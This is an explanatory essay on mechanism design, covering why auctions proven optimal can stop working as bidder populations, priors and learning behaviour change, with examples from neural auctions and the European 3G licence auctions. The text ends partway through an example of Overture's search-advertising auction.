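# Why a mechanism proven optimal at one time may fail later in adaptive systems

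## What does a proof of optimality establish?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that works out rules for people who pursue their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome and payments. Auctions and the schemes that match kidney donors with patients are both mechanisms. The designer is whoever chooses the rules, such as an auctioneer, a platform or a regulator, and a participant is any person, firm or program that acts under them. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 prize in economics, Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. An economist can then predict the outcome, given assumptions about what participants want and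 believe.

Much of mechanism design consists of proofs. Theorems show, for example, that a certain auction earns the seller more on average than any other could, or that no bidder in a certain auction gains by lying. A theorem does not expire, but a mechanism proven optimal may still fail years later. The AI researcher Tshilidzi Marwala warned of this in August 2026, in the United Nations University's *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*: "In adaptive systems, what was proven yesterday might not hold tomorrow." He was writing about markets full of learning programs, which can perform flawlessly in testing and then adopt unforeseen strategies in use, and he called for continuous auditing and other oversight.

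Every optimality theorem has the form "if these conditions hold, this mechanism is best". The theorem stays true, but the mechanism may fail later because the conditions describe a particular population of participants, and populations change. A static guarantee is a property proved at design time for one fixed model of the participants and their surroundings. Whether it still applies depends on the conditions the proof assumed.

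### Values, reports and honesty

Suppose a seller has one item. Each bidder $i$ has a value $v_i$, the most that bidder would pay, and nobody else knows it. The bidder submits a report $b_i$, which may differ from $v_i$. A bidder who wins and pays $p$ gains $v_i - p$, and one who loses and pays nothing gains zero. The designer has only a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values. In the examples below, the prior is usually uniform on [0,1], so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

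A mechanism is truthful, or incentive compatible, when honest reporting is each participant's best choice. The definition comes in two strengths, which Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, states for mechanisms of every kind. In the strong version honesty is a dominant strategy, an action at least as good as any other whatever the others do:

$$u_i(v_i, b_{-i}) \ge u_i(b_i, b_{-i}) \quad \text{for every } v_i,\ b_i \text{ and } b_{-i}$$

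Here $b_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's reports and $u_i$ for the gain of a bidder whose true value is $v_i$. The weaker, Bayesian version requires the inequality to hold only on average over the other bidders' values, drawn from the prior, assuming those bidders report honestly. Bayesian truthfulness therefore depends on the prior, unlike dominant-strategy truthfulness.

A first-price auction is truthful in neither sense. The highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so an honest bid always gains nothing, and bidders bid less than their value. Vickrey calculated in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) that with N bidders and a uniform prior, each should bid (N − 1)/N of their value, which is half when there are two bidders. These strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that no bidder gains by changing only their own strategy.

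By the revelation principle, every mechanism with an equilibrium has a counterpart in which participants simply report their values, honesty is an equilibrium, and everyone can expect the same payoff as before. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) proves this in a few lines. The designer asks for the values, works out the strategy each participant would have used in the original game, and carries it out for them. For the two-bidder first-price auction, the designer halves each reported value and treats the result as a bid. If a bidder could gain by lying to the designer, they could also have gained by changing strategy in the original game, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. To prove a claim about all possible auctions, including those nobody has thought of, it is therefore enough to search the ones in which honesty is an equilibrium.

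Bidders report honestly only as long as doing so remains an equilibrium. Suppose a bidder with value 0.6 faces one honest rival under the halving rule. A report of $r$ wins with probability $r$, and the winner pays $r/2$, so the bidder's expected gain is $r(0.6 - r/2)$, which is largest at $r = 0.6$. If a second honest rival joins and the designer keeps the same rule, the bidder has to beat two reports. The expected gain becomes $r^2(0.6 - r/2)$, which is largest at $r = 0.8$. The bidder now gains by exaggerating, even though the proof for two bidders is still correct.

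### The second-price auction

Vickrey's own proposal is more robust. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. A bidder who wins pays the highest rival bid, $m$, regardless of their own bid.

- Suppose $v > m$. An honest bid wins and gains $v - m$. Any other bid above $m$ gains exactly the same, and a bid below $m$ loses the item and the gain with it.
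- Suppose $v < m$. An honest bid loses and gains zero. Only a bid above $m$ would win, and the winner would then pay more than the item is worth to them.

If the bidder's value $v$ equals the top rival bid $m$, the gain is zero whether the bidder wins or loses. For example, a bidder with value 10 gains 3 by winning against a top rival bid of 7, but would lose 2 by outbidding a rival bid of 12.

This proof does not depend on the prior, the number of rivals or their intelligence, because it covers every possible $m$. It also holds with a reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, because a reserve works like one more rival bid. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, state that result for *fixed* reserve prices. The restriction matters because if the seller sets tomorrow's reserve from today's bids, a bid influences more than today's result. The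 proof also treats $m$ as given, so it does not cover a bidder who arranges for $m$ to be lower. Vickrey knew this and included the absence of collusion as an assumption in the argument.

### Myerson's optimal auction

An auction can lead bidders to report their true values and still earn the seller little. Myerson asked which rules would maximize the seller's expected revenue, assuming a known set of bidders whose values are drawn independently from known distributions and who care only about their expected gain.

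With a single buyer, the revenue-maximizing mechanism is a posted price. If the buyer's value is uniform on [0,1], they accept a price $p$ with probability $1 - p$, so expected revenue is $p(1 - p)$, which peaks at 1/4 when $p = 1/2$. At that price, the buyer declines half the time, even though they would have paid a lower price.

For two such buyers, the University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial 8 Solutions* (2026), a set of worked answers for a course on algorithmic game theory, derives the corresponding figures. A second-price auction without a reserve earns the lower of the two values, which averages 1/3. With a reserve of 1/2 there are three possibilities:

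| Values | Probability | Average price | Contribution to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | no sale | 0 |
| Exactly one above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The total is 5/12, a quarter more than without the reserve. However, the reserve also creates a one-in-four chance that the item stays unsold even though both bidders want it.

To show that no auction whatever beats 5/12, Myerson rewrote the seller's problem in terms of what economists now call the virtual value:

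$$\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)}$$

A bidder with value $v$ has virtual value $\varphi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)}$, where $F(v)$ is the probability that a bidder's value is at most $v$ and $f$ is the density. The subtracted fraction reflects what the seller gives up on higher-value buyers in order to serve this one. In any truthful auction that leaves the lowest possible type of bidder with no surplus, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of whoever gets the item. The seller therefore does best by selling to the bidder with the highest virtual value and keeping the item if every virtual value is negative. For the uniform prior on $[0,1]$, $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, which crosses zero at 1/2, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

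Every step of the proof depends on the prior and on who the bidders are. In another of the Edinburgh exercises, one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's on [0, 3/2]. If the first bids 0.7 and the second bids 0.8, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.1, so the *lower* bidder wins and, under Myerson's payment rule, pays 0.55, the smallest bid that would still have won. A second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 would be suboptimal for this pair. "Optimal" also means the best result that rules can achieve with a given set of bidders. A second-price auction with no reserve brings in 1/2 on average from three uniform bidders, more than the 5/12 that the optimal auction brings in from two. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved more generally that, when bidders share the same well-behaved prior, a second-price auction with no reserve and one extra bidder brings in at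 least as much on average as the optimal auction without that bidder.

### The theorem as a conditional

The result for a seller who uses the optimal auction round after round depends on five premises. If all five hold, no other mechanism earns more on average, and honest bidding is every bidder's best choice.

1. The prior is right: bidders' values follow the distribution that the designer assumed. When they stop doing so the reserve is in the wrong place and the seller forgoes revenue.
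2. The participants are the ones in the model. When a bidder with a different distribution arrives, the old ranking of bids can pick the wrong winner, and in a mechanism that is only Bayesian truthful a mere change in numbers can make lying pay.
3. Bidders can do nothing except bid. Once learning agents can also pay one another the second-price auction is unstable, as *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves with a scheme in which the top bidder's rivals bid zero in return for a tiny payment.
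4. Bidders are myopic, which means that they care only about the payoff of the current round. A patient bidder may accept losses now to mislead a platform that learns from bids; *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes how an established advertiser could bid low and let a newcomer win until the platform marks the newcomer's score down.
5. Bidders choose by working out their best action. If they leave the bidding to programs that learn by trial, honesty towards the program can cease to be the best policy, and Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found this in second-price auctions, where users gain by giving their own program a false value.

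The theorem's claim about revenue depends on all five premises, but its claim about honest bidding in the second-price auction does not depend on the prior or the list of participants. Myerson made the same observation about optimal auctions in general. If the seller has the densities wrong, bidders still have no reason to lie, but the auction may no longer maximize revenue.

Vickrey saw a version of this problem when, before turning to auctions, he considered a public agency that sets the price of a commodity from what traders report. He thought such an agency might withstand misreports in a static situation. Where the right price keeps moving, the agency would also have to persuade traders that their tactical moves would not influence future prices, which is much harder. The premises of an optimality proof can now fail faster than in Vickrey's time, because a program can revise its bidding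 after every round. According to Novikov, learning AI systems became both participants in mechanisms and designers of them in 2023.

### Three different losses

One way a mechanism can fail is to lose optimality, meaning that another set of rules would now do better by the designer's own measure. In an auction with an outdated reserve price, for example, bidders still bid honestly and the highest bidder still wins, but the seller earns less than it could, with no visible sign of trouble.

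A mechanism stops being truthful when some participant can gain by misreporting. This hurts a designer who treats the reports as true values, for instance to update the prior, but the outcome may be no worse. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, but the bidder with the higher value still wins and the seller earns 1/3 on average, the same as in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

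A mechanism can also fail to produce the intended outcome while honesty remains a dominant strategy. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 0.6 and 0.9. If the weaker bidder bids 1 and the stronger bids 0, the weaker bidder gets the item for nothing. To win, the stronger bidder would have to bid above 1 and pay 1 for an item they value at 0.9. Neither bidder can gain by changing only their own bid, so this is a bad equilibrium that exists alongside the honest one. Optimality proofs usually establish what Novikov calls partial implementation, which means that at least one equilibrium produces the outcome the designer wants. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to produce it.

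Myerson's paper gives an example of an optimal auction that can lose the seller money. Two bidders each value the object at either 10 or 100, and their values tend to match. An auction that includes side-bets between the seller and the bidders earns 70 on average if both bidders report their values honestly, which is the most any auction can earn. But in a second equilibrium, both bidders always claim the low value, and the seller gives away the object and 20 units of money. Myerson noted that other optimal auctions for the same example avoid this equilibrium. The proof of optimality does not establish which of the two equilibria real bidders will reach.

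### Regret and no-regret learning

Equilibrium theory mostly ignores how participants reach an equilibrium. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) point out in *Agentic Markets* that the theory assumes participants play one from the start, even though a bidding program seldom has the information about others' costs and values needed to compute one. A learning agent, a program that acts for a user and adjusts its behaviour based on past results, may settle into an equilibrium, cycle around it or behave chaotically. Analysing such programs requires a different assumption about how they choose, usually one about regret.

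Regret is how much more the best single fixed action would have earned than what the learner actually played. Over T rounds,

$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_t(a) - u_t(a_t) \right]$$

where $a_t$ is the action played in round $t$ and $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in that round. Take a bidder with value 10 in a repeated first-price auction who can bid 4 or 7, and let the highest rival bids in three rounds be 3, 6 and 2.

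| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bid 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Always bid 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Played: 7, 4, 4 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The best fixed bid would have earned 12 and the learner earned 9, so regret is 3, or 1 per round. Regret is a modest standard because it measures the learner only against bidders who never change their bid. A bidder with perfect foresight would have bid 4, 7 and 4 and earned 15.

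A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule whose average regret per round, $R(T)/T$, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Under the standard definition, given in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), this must hold for any sequence of payoffs, including one chosen by an adversary. Always playing the action that has earned the most so far does not meet this definition. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that payoffs can alternate so that the leading action always earns nothing in the next round, while playing either action throughout would have earned a payoff in about half the rounds. Every deterministic rule has a similar weakness, so a no-regret algorithm has to randomise.

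The best-known one, exponential weights, is more likely to play an action the higher that action's past total. If payoffs lie between 0 and $h$, the probability of playing an action with past total $U$ is proportional to $(1+\epsilon)^{U/h}$, where $\epsilon$ sets how fast the algorithm reacts. In the example above, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $h = 6$, the probability of bidding 4 is 1/2 in round one, about 0.59 after the win at that price, and 1/2 again once both totals are 6. Expected regret over the three rounds is about 1.8. For $k$ actions and $n$ rounds, a suitable $\epsilon$ keeps expected regret per round below $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, that bound is about 0.17 after a hundred rounds and 0.017 after ten thousand. Many such algorithms are also mean-based, which means they almost never pick an action whose past total is clearly worse than another's.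 *Mean-based algorithms* (2026) links this property to their being exploitable.

Hartline calls the no-regret condition a relaxed notion of rationality. Participants who always play a best response satisfy it, but so do many less clever ones. This makes it a plausible assumption about software but a weak one for a designer to rely on. For example, if the two bidders with values 0.6 and 0.9 bid 1 and 0 respectively in every round, the weaker bidder gains the full 0.6 each time and cannot do better, while no fixed bid would have earned the stronger bidder more than zero. Both have zero regret, yet the seller gives the item to the wrong bidder for free in every round.

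## What is lost when the population changes and the rules do not?

An optimality proof can stop applying even if nobody learns, makes mistakes or colludes. Everyone may still work out their best action, but if incomes fall or a rival product appears, buyers may no longer pay what they used to. This is a distribution shift, a change in participants' values or circumstances after the designer has fixed the rules. Depending on the mechanism, it may lose only its optimality, or it may also stop eliciting honest reports. A designer who keeps revising the rules can also cause shifts, but this section covers those with outside causes.

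### A price set for last year's buyers

For a single buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1], the seller's best price is 1/2. If the value is instead uniform between 0 and some ceiling $\bar v$, Myerson's virtual value is $2v - \bar v$, as Kong, Liu and colleagues note in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), so the best price is half the ceiling. A seller who goes on charging 1/2 after the ceiling has moved gets the following results:

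| Buyer's value uniform on | Chance of a sale at 1/2 | Revenue at 1/2 | Best price | Revenue at best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| [0, 0.6] | 1/6 | 0.083 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| [0, 0.4] | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| [0, 2] | 3/4 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.50 |

The buyer has no reason to lie in any of these cases. They accept if the item is worth more to them than the price, so only revenue is at stake. As long as the ceiling is at least 1/2, a seller who keeps the old price loses a share $(1 - 1/\bar v)^2$ of the revenue the best price would earn. The loss is about 1% if the ceiling is 10% higher or lower than expected, 25% if it doubles, and 100% if it halves, so a price that is too high does more damage than one that is too low.

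An auction with an outdated reserve price can earn less than one with no reserve. If two bidders' values in a second-price auction fall to uniform on [0, 0.6], the auction earns 0.154 on average with the old reserve of 1/2, 0.2 with no reserve, and 0.25 with the best reserve of 0.3. If values instead rise to uniform on [0, 2], the auction earns 0.75 on average with the old reserve, which is more than the 0.67 it would earn with no reserve but less than the 0.83 it would earn with the best one.

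The seller may not notice that the old price is no longer optimal. As Feng and Liu point out in *Stable Mechanisms* (2026), a posted price reveals only whether each buyer's value exceeds it, so the seller learns just one point on the distribution of values. Suppose the lower half of buyers stay as they were, while the values of the upper half, once spread evenly over [1/2, 1], are now spread evenly over [1/2, 3/2]. Half of all buyers still accept a price of 1/2, so sales stay the same. But a price of 3/4 would now earn an average of 0.281 per buyer instead of 0.25.

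Feng and Liu ask which mechanisms can persist when the designer's only information comes from the mechanism itself. They call a mechanism stable if it is optimal under some belief that fits those data, and robustly stable if it remains so when a little true information about values becomes known. A posted price is robustly stable exactly when it is a local maximum of revenue. If revenue has a single peak, as it does for all the uniform distributions in the table, only the best price is robustly stable. But a population that splits into two groups can produce two peaks. Suppose three quarters of buyers have values uniform on [0,1] and the rest have values close to 3. A price of 2/3 earns 1/3, and slightly higher or lower prices earn less, so it is robustly stable even though a price just under 3 would earn about 0.75.

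A second-price auction gives the seller more information, because honest bidders bid what the item is worth to them. Anyone who checks the bids can see that values have dropped, although bidders who value the item below the reserve price may not bid.

### When honesty depends on the prior

Under the halving rule, the higher of two bidders wins and pays half their own report. This keeps bidders honest as long as values are uniform. But suppose the rival's values now follow the distribution function $F(x) = x^2$, which raises their average from 1/2 to 2/3, and the rival stays honest. A bidder who reports $r$ then wins with probability $r^2$, the same as against two honest rivals with uniform values. If the bidder's true value is $v$, the expected gain is $r^2(v - r/2)$. This is largest at $r = \tfrac{4}{3}v$, so the best report is a third above the true value, capped at 1.

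For a bidder with value 0.6, the best report is 0.8. The table compares it with honesty:

| Rival's report | Gain from reporting 0.6 | Gain from reporting 0.8 | Probability if uniform | Probability if $F(x) = x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Exaggerating by reporting 0.8 costs 0.1 against a weak rival and earns 0.2 against a middling one. Under the uniform prior, weak rivals are common enough that honesty earns more on average, 0.18 compared with 0.16. After the shift, honesty earns 0.108 and exaggerating earns 0.128. If the rival had become weaker instead, with $F(x) = \sqrt{x}$, the best report would be two thirds of the true value.

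In a second-price auction, bidding honestly does at least as well as any other bid in every row of such a table, so the probability of each row doesn't matter. This is the practical difference between dominant-strategy and Bayesian truthfulness. Feng and Liu observe that under a dominant-strategy rule, bidders' behaviour does not depend on their beliefs about other people's values. Under the halving rule, a rumour that rivals have become richer is enough to change those beliefs and make bidders exaggerate.

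The seller is not necessarily worse off. If both bidders' values now follow the distribution $x^2$ and the rules accept reports above 1, each bidder reports 4/3 of their value in the new equilibrium, so the higher-value bidder still wins. The seller earns 0.533 on average, the same as in a second-price auction and more than the 0.4 that honest reports would have brought. But the reports overstate every bidder's value by a third.

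A cap on reports makes things worse because it creates ties. If the highest report allowed is 1, then in equilibrium every bidder with a value above about 0.61 reports exactly 1. When two such bidders meet, the seller has to toss a coin. As a result, the item goes to the bidder who values it less in about one in five of all auctions.

### Auctions learned from samples

In both examples, the designer can work out the best rules with a formula. There is no general formula for auctions of several different items, and even the case of two bidders and two items was unsolved when *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) proposed training neural networks to serve as auctions. In their system, RegretNet, one network turns the bids into each bidder's probability of getting each item. A second network charges each bidder a fraction of the value they declared for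 what they get, so an honest bidder never pays more than their expected value. The auction has to be made truthful through training, because the architecture does not ensure it.

The training procedure penalises the network whenever lying pays. For each bidder it estimates the most they could gain by misreporting while the others stay honest, averaged over the distribution $F$ of values:

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim F}\left[\max_{r}\, G_i(r, v) - G_i(v_i, v)\right]$$

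Here $G_i(r, v)$ is what bidder $i$ gains by reporting $r$ when the bidders' true values are $v$ and the others report honestly. Dütting and colleagues call this regret, but "misreporting gain" is clearer because a learning bidder's regret is a different quantity.

In practice the program works with sampled sets of values, 640,000 of them in the original experiments. For each set and each bidder, it starts from a false report and improves it in 25 small steps, each towards whatever earns that bidder more. It then adjusts the network to reduce

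$$-\text{revenue} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \hat g_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \hat g_i\Big)^2$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the average gain it found on the sample and the weights $\lambda_i$ and $\rho$ set the size of the penalty. From time to time it raises $\lambda_i$ by $\rho\,\hat g_i$, so the penalty keeps growing for as long as lying pays.

With one bidder and two items whose values are uniform on [0,1], the best truthful auction earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554, which was possible only because it was slightly untruthful. The bidder could gain less than 0.001 on average by misreporting.

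A small average gain from lying can also hide large gains in rare cases. If lying earned a bidder 0.1 in 1% of cases and nothing in the rest, the average gain would be 0.001. If the population shifted so that those cases made up 20% of the total, the average would rise to 0.02 with no change to the network. Dütting and colleagues proved that, given enough samples, a low average gain on the sample carries over to new values, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Their proof assumes that the new values come from the same distribution $F$ as the sample.

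Some later systems also depend on the prior for truthfulness. *A Survey of Online Auction Mechanism Design Using Deep Learning Approaches* (2021) describes an extension of RegretNet for bidders with budgets that can also be trained for Bayesian truthfulness. If the population changed, even a perfectly trained network of this kind could stop giving bidders a reason to bid honestly, in the same way as the halving rule.

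The search for profitable lies may also miss the best ones, in which case the published figures are too low. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, searched more carefully. They first found the best lie about each item separately, by trying a thousand possible values, and then used those lies as starting points for a joint search. For three bidders and ten items, with values from the training distribution, they obtained these figures:

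| System | Misreporting gain, original method | Misreporting gain, new search | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's figure held up. Its original evaluation used 1,000 starting points for each search, whereas RegretFormer's used one. A gain of 0.366 from bidding dishonestly is very large here. The ten items are worth at most 7.5 on average to whoever values them most, so after paying 6.18, three honest bidders would keep no more than 0.44 each. RegretFormer's apparent lead in revenue therefore depends on honest bids, which its bidders have strong reasons not to make even before any shift.

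### Outside the training distribution

In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that both revenue and incentives can degrade sharply if bidder populations, the correlations between bidders' values or the range of possible values change. They report no experiment of their own, and they list designing learned mechanisms that degrade gracefully as an open problem.

A shift in the population can easily produce cases unlike any in the training sample. With three bidders and ten items, each sampled case consists of 30 values. If the distribution of values changes from uniform on [0, 1] to uniform on [0, 0.6], each value is still within the range the network trained on. But the chance that all 30 values in a training case were below 0.6 is $0.6^{30}$, or about one in 4.5 million, so a sample of 640,000 most likely contained no such case. The network may still perform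 well there, since neural networks often interpolate well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*, prove a guarantee that does reach other distributions. Their network, RPF-Net, divides resources such as computing time among users without charging them. If the average misreporting gain is at most $\epsilon$ on the training distribution $F'$, then on another distribution $F$ it is at most

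$$\epsilon + 2M\,\bar v\,\bar x\; d_{TV}(F, F')$$

where $M$ is the number of resources and $\bar v$ and $\bar x$ are the largest possible value and demand. The last factor is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $F$ and $F'$ give to any event. The bound works because the gain from lying has a ceiling in every case, so moving a little probability from some cases to others can raise the average only a little. The same reasoning applies to auctions like RegretNet, where a lie can never earn a bidder more than the items are worth to them.

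The bound is not very informative for sizeable shifts. With two resources and values and demands of at most 1, a distance of 0.01 adds 0.04 to the permitted gain, about ten times the actual misreporting gain (0.0037) of the hand-designed rule that RPF-Net was meant to improve on. Distances also grow quickly with the number of values. When two bidders each have values for two items, the fall from [0, 1] to [0, 0.6] produces a distance of 0.87.

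Zeng and colleagues measured losses much smaller than the bound allows. They trained one version of RPF-Net on values with random noise and another on values that users had misreported to exploit the older rule, then tested both on true values. The average gain from misreporting was 0.00053 after training on noisy data and 0.00074 after training on misreported data, compared with 0.00040 after training on true values. The fairness of the allocations hardly changed. These results are encouraging for mild contamination, but the experiment had only two users and two resources, and the noise was typically only about 0.01, a far smaller change than a fall in the ceiling from 1 to 0.6.

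There is also some evidence from real bids. *Learn then Decide* (2025) used records from a US spectrum auction, with one licence type as the target population and the others as training data for the paper's own method. MyersonNet, a neural version of Myerson's auction, did worst of the mechanisms compared. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the shift, because bids for the different licence types had broadly similar distributions and some comparisons used only 10 or 50 bids, very little data for a neural network.

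Whether a change in the population can give bidders a reason to lie in a learned auction depends on how the designer discouraged lying. RegretNet relies on a penalty, which works only for the cases examined in training. RochetNet, a system for a single buyer, in effect learns a menu of allocations and prices and gives the buyer whichever entry is best according to their report. Lying can't get the buyer a better entry, whatever the distribution, so a shift reduces only revenue, as with a posted price. The disadvantage, according to An and Du, is that such architectures can represent fewer auctions.

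Another option is to certify a finished network. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) reports that all of its RegretNet auctions passed verification as fully truthful. The paper's main method earns somewhat more than RegretNet but needs the exact joint distribution of the bidders' values, while RegretNet needs only samples. Designers can also choose rules that need no prior, though these usually earn less revenue.

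A network can adjust to some shifts if it receives information about who is bidding. Kong and colleagues examined CITransNet, which takes public features of the bidders and items as inputs along with the bids. In auctions with two bidders and one item, they found an internal signal that nearly separated the cases where Myerson's rule leads to a sale from those where it does not. The signal was higher in a randomly chosen sale than in a randomly chosen no-sale case 96% of the time. A network like this can learn to charge more to bidders whose features indicate a higher maximum value for the item. But if the same kinds of bidders become poorer, their features stay the same and the network keeps applying the old reserve price.

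## Have working mechanisms failed once participants adapted?

Participants can make a mechanism fail by changing what they do, even if their values stay the same. The clearest evidence would be a mechanism that worked, kept its rules, and then stopped working because participants had learned something. Real cases are less clear because values, rules and participants tend to change together. Three are well documented: the European auctions of mobile phone licences in 2000 and 2001, an early auction for search advertisements, and kidney exchange in the United States. None of these mechanisms had a proof of optimality like Myerson's, but each relied on some of the same premises.

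### The 3G licence auctions

In spring 2000, the British government auctioned five licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phone networks and raised 39 billion euros, about 650 euros per inhabitant. In July, the Netherlands sold five licences under similar rules and raised less than 3 billion euros, about 170 euros per inhabitant. The Dutch government had forecast almost 10 billion. Both countries used an ascending auction, in which firms keep outbidding one another until nobody wants to go higher, and neither let a firm win more than one licence.

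Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, blames the Dutch result mainly on the number of incumbents, the firms that already ran mobile networks. Britain had four incumbents and five licences, so at least one licence had to go to a newcomer, and nine newcomers entered. The Netherlands had five incumbents for its five licences. Klemperer was not a neutral judge, since he had been the British government's principal auction theorist.

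A licence is worth more to an incumbent than to a newcomer, because the incumbent already has customers, a brand and part of the network. Van Damme (2002) gives a rough calculation in *The Dutch UMTS-Auction*. If each subscriber brings in 3,000 euros, discounted to the present, and the market has 6 million subscribers, an incumbent with a third of them earns 6 billion euros. It spends perhaps 1 billion on its network, so the licence is worth 5 billion. A newcomer with a tenth of the market earns 1.8 billion and spends about 1.3 billion, so the licence is worth 0.5 billion. In an ascending auction, the incumbent can always top the newcomer's latest bid, so the newcomer can expect to lose and get nothing for the cost of preparing a bid.

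Strong foreign firms such as Deutsche Telekom, DoCoMo and Hutchison formed partnerships with Dutch incumbents instead of bidding against them. Only one newcomer, Versatel, took part. It stopped bidding after the incumbent Telfort threatened to sue it for damages, alleging that Versatel expected to lose and was bidding only to raise its rivals' costs or gain access to their networks.

The Dutch government misapplied a design whose assumption about who would take part did not hold in the Netherlands, and bidders did not have to learn anything new to beat it. Klemperer and another economist, Emiel Maasland, both predicted before the auction that few newcomers would turn up. The British team had noticed the same danger in its own plans. When it expected to sell only four licences, it planned to end the auction with sealed bids from the last five firms, to give a weaker firm some chance of winning.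 It dropped the sealed round once a fifth licence became available.

Van Damme reports that Dutch officials were satisfied with a similar auction in 1998 and saw little need to change the design. He also questions whether the 2000 auction should count as a failure, since raising revenue was not an official goal. But he concludes that the designers took too little care to achieve the official goals, which were an efficient allocation and a competitive market.

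The later auctions are better evidence of adaptation. In this table, the numbers of incumbents and licences come from van Damme and the revenues from Klemperer:

| Auction | Incumbents | Licences | Bidders | Euros per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, March–April 2000 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 650 |
| Netherlands, July 2000 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 170 |
| Germany, July–August 2000 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 615 |
| Italy, October 2000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
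| Austria, November 2000 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Switzerland, November–December 2000 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Like Britain, Italy had four incumbents and five licences, and it used roughly the same auction design, but only six firms bid. According to Klemperer, firms had by then learned who their strongest rivals were. Losers in an ascending auction drop out in public, which reveals roughly how much they are willing to pay. After the British auction, firms that knew they were outmatched stayed away or joined forces. Two of the British losers, Sonera and Telefónica, teamed up for the Italian auction. Klemperer thinks firms had also learned how expensive a competitive auction could be, and had become better at forming joint ventures to avoid one. In Switzerland, the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the auction was due to begin. That left one bidder per licence, and the four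 paid little more than the reserve price.

Austria copied the German auction, in which firms bid for twelve blocks of spectrum and needed two or three blocks for a licence. In Germany, the two dominant firms could have settled early for two blocks each. Instead, they pushed the price up, gave up before driving out any of the weaker firms, and paid far more for the same two blocks each. Three months later, six firms competed in Austria. The week before, the largest incumbent, Telekom Austria, said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others behaved similarly, but would bid for a third if a rival did. Bidding stopped soon after it started. The premise that bidders can only bid had failed, since a firm could also make offers and threats through the press.

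The main rival explanation is that the licences had lost value. Telecom share prices in Europe fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss auctions. A loss of value cannot explain the Dutch result, because German bidders paid 615 euros per head that same summer. It probably explains some of the later decline, but not most of it. In the week before the Swiss auction was due to start, analysts still expected it to raise 400 to 600 euros per head. When the number of Swiss bidders fell to four, the share price of one of them, Swisscom, jumped. Klemperer cites an estimate that the jump implied investors now expected the bidders to pay several hundred euros less per head.

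Government carelessness is harder to rule out. Britain had kept the right to cancel its auction if too few firms entered, while the Swiss government tried to change its rules at the last minute and found it was legally bound by them. Switzerland and Austria also set very low reserve prices, even though earlier auctions had shown what firms would pay. A higher reserve would have made the same bidders pay more. Italy and Austria are therefore the best evidence here that bidders learned to beat a design that had worked, but half a dozen auctions are too few to show how much of the lost revenue was due to learning.

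Denmark's auction in September 2001 supports Klemperer's account of why newcomers stayed away. It had as many incumbents as licences, four of each. Equal numbers had hurt the Dutch auction, but Denmark used sealed bids. A newcomer won a licence, and the auction raised 95 euros per head, almost double what most analysts expected by then.

### Overture's bidding cycles

Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, auctioned the advertising positions next to search results. For each search term, the highest bidder got the top position, the next highest got the second, and so on. Advertisers paid their own bid each time someone clicked on their advertisement. This was a first-price auction, but it differed from the one Vickrey analysed because advertisers could change their bids at any time in response to each other's.

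*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) illustrates what happens next with an example in which one advertiser values a click at 60 cents, the other values it at 80 cents, and the minimum bid is 5 cents.

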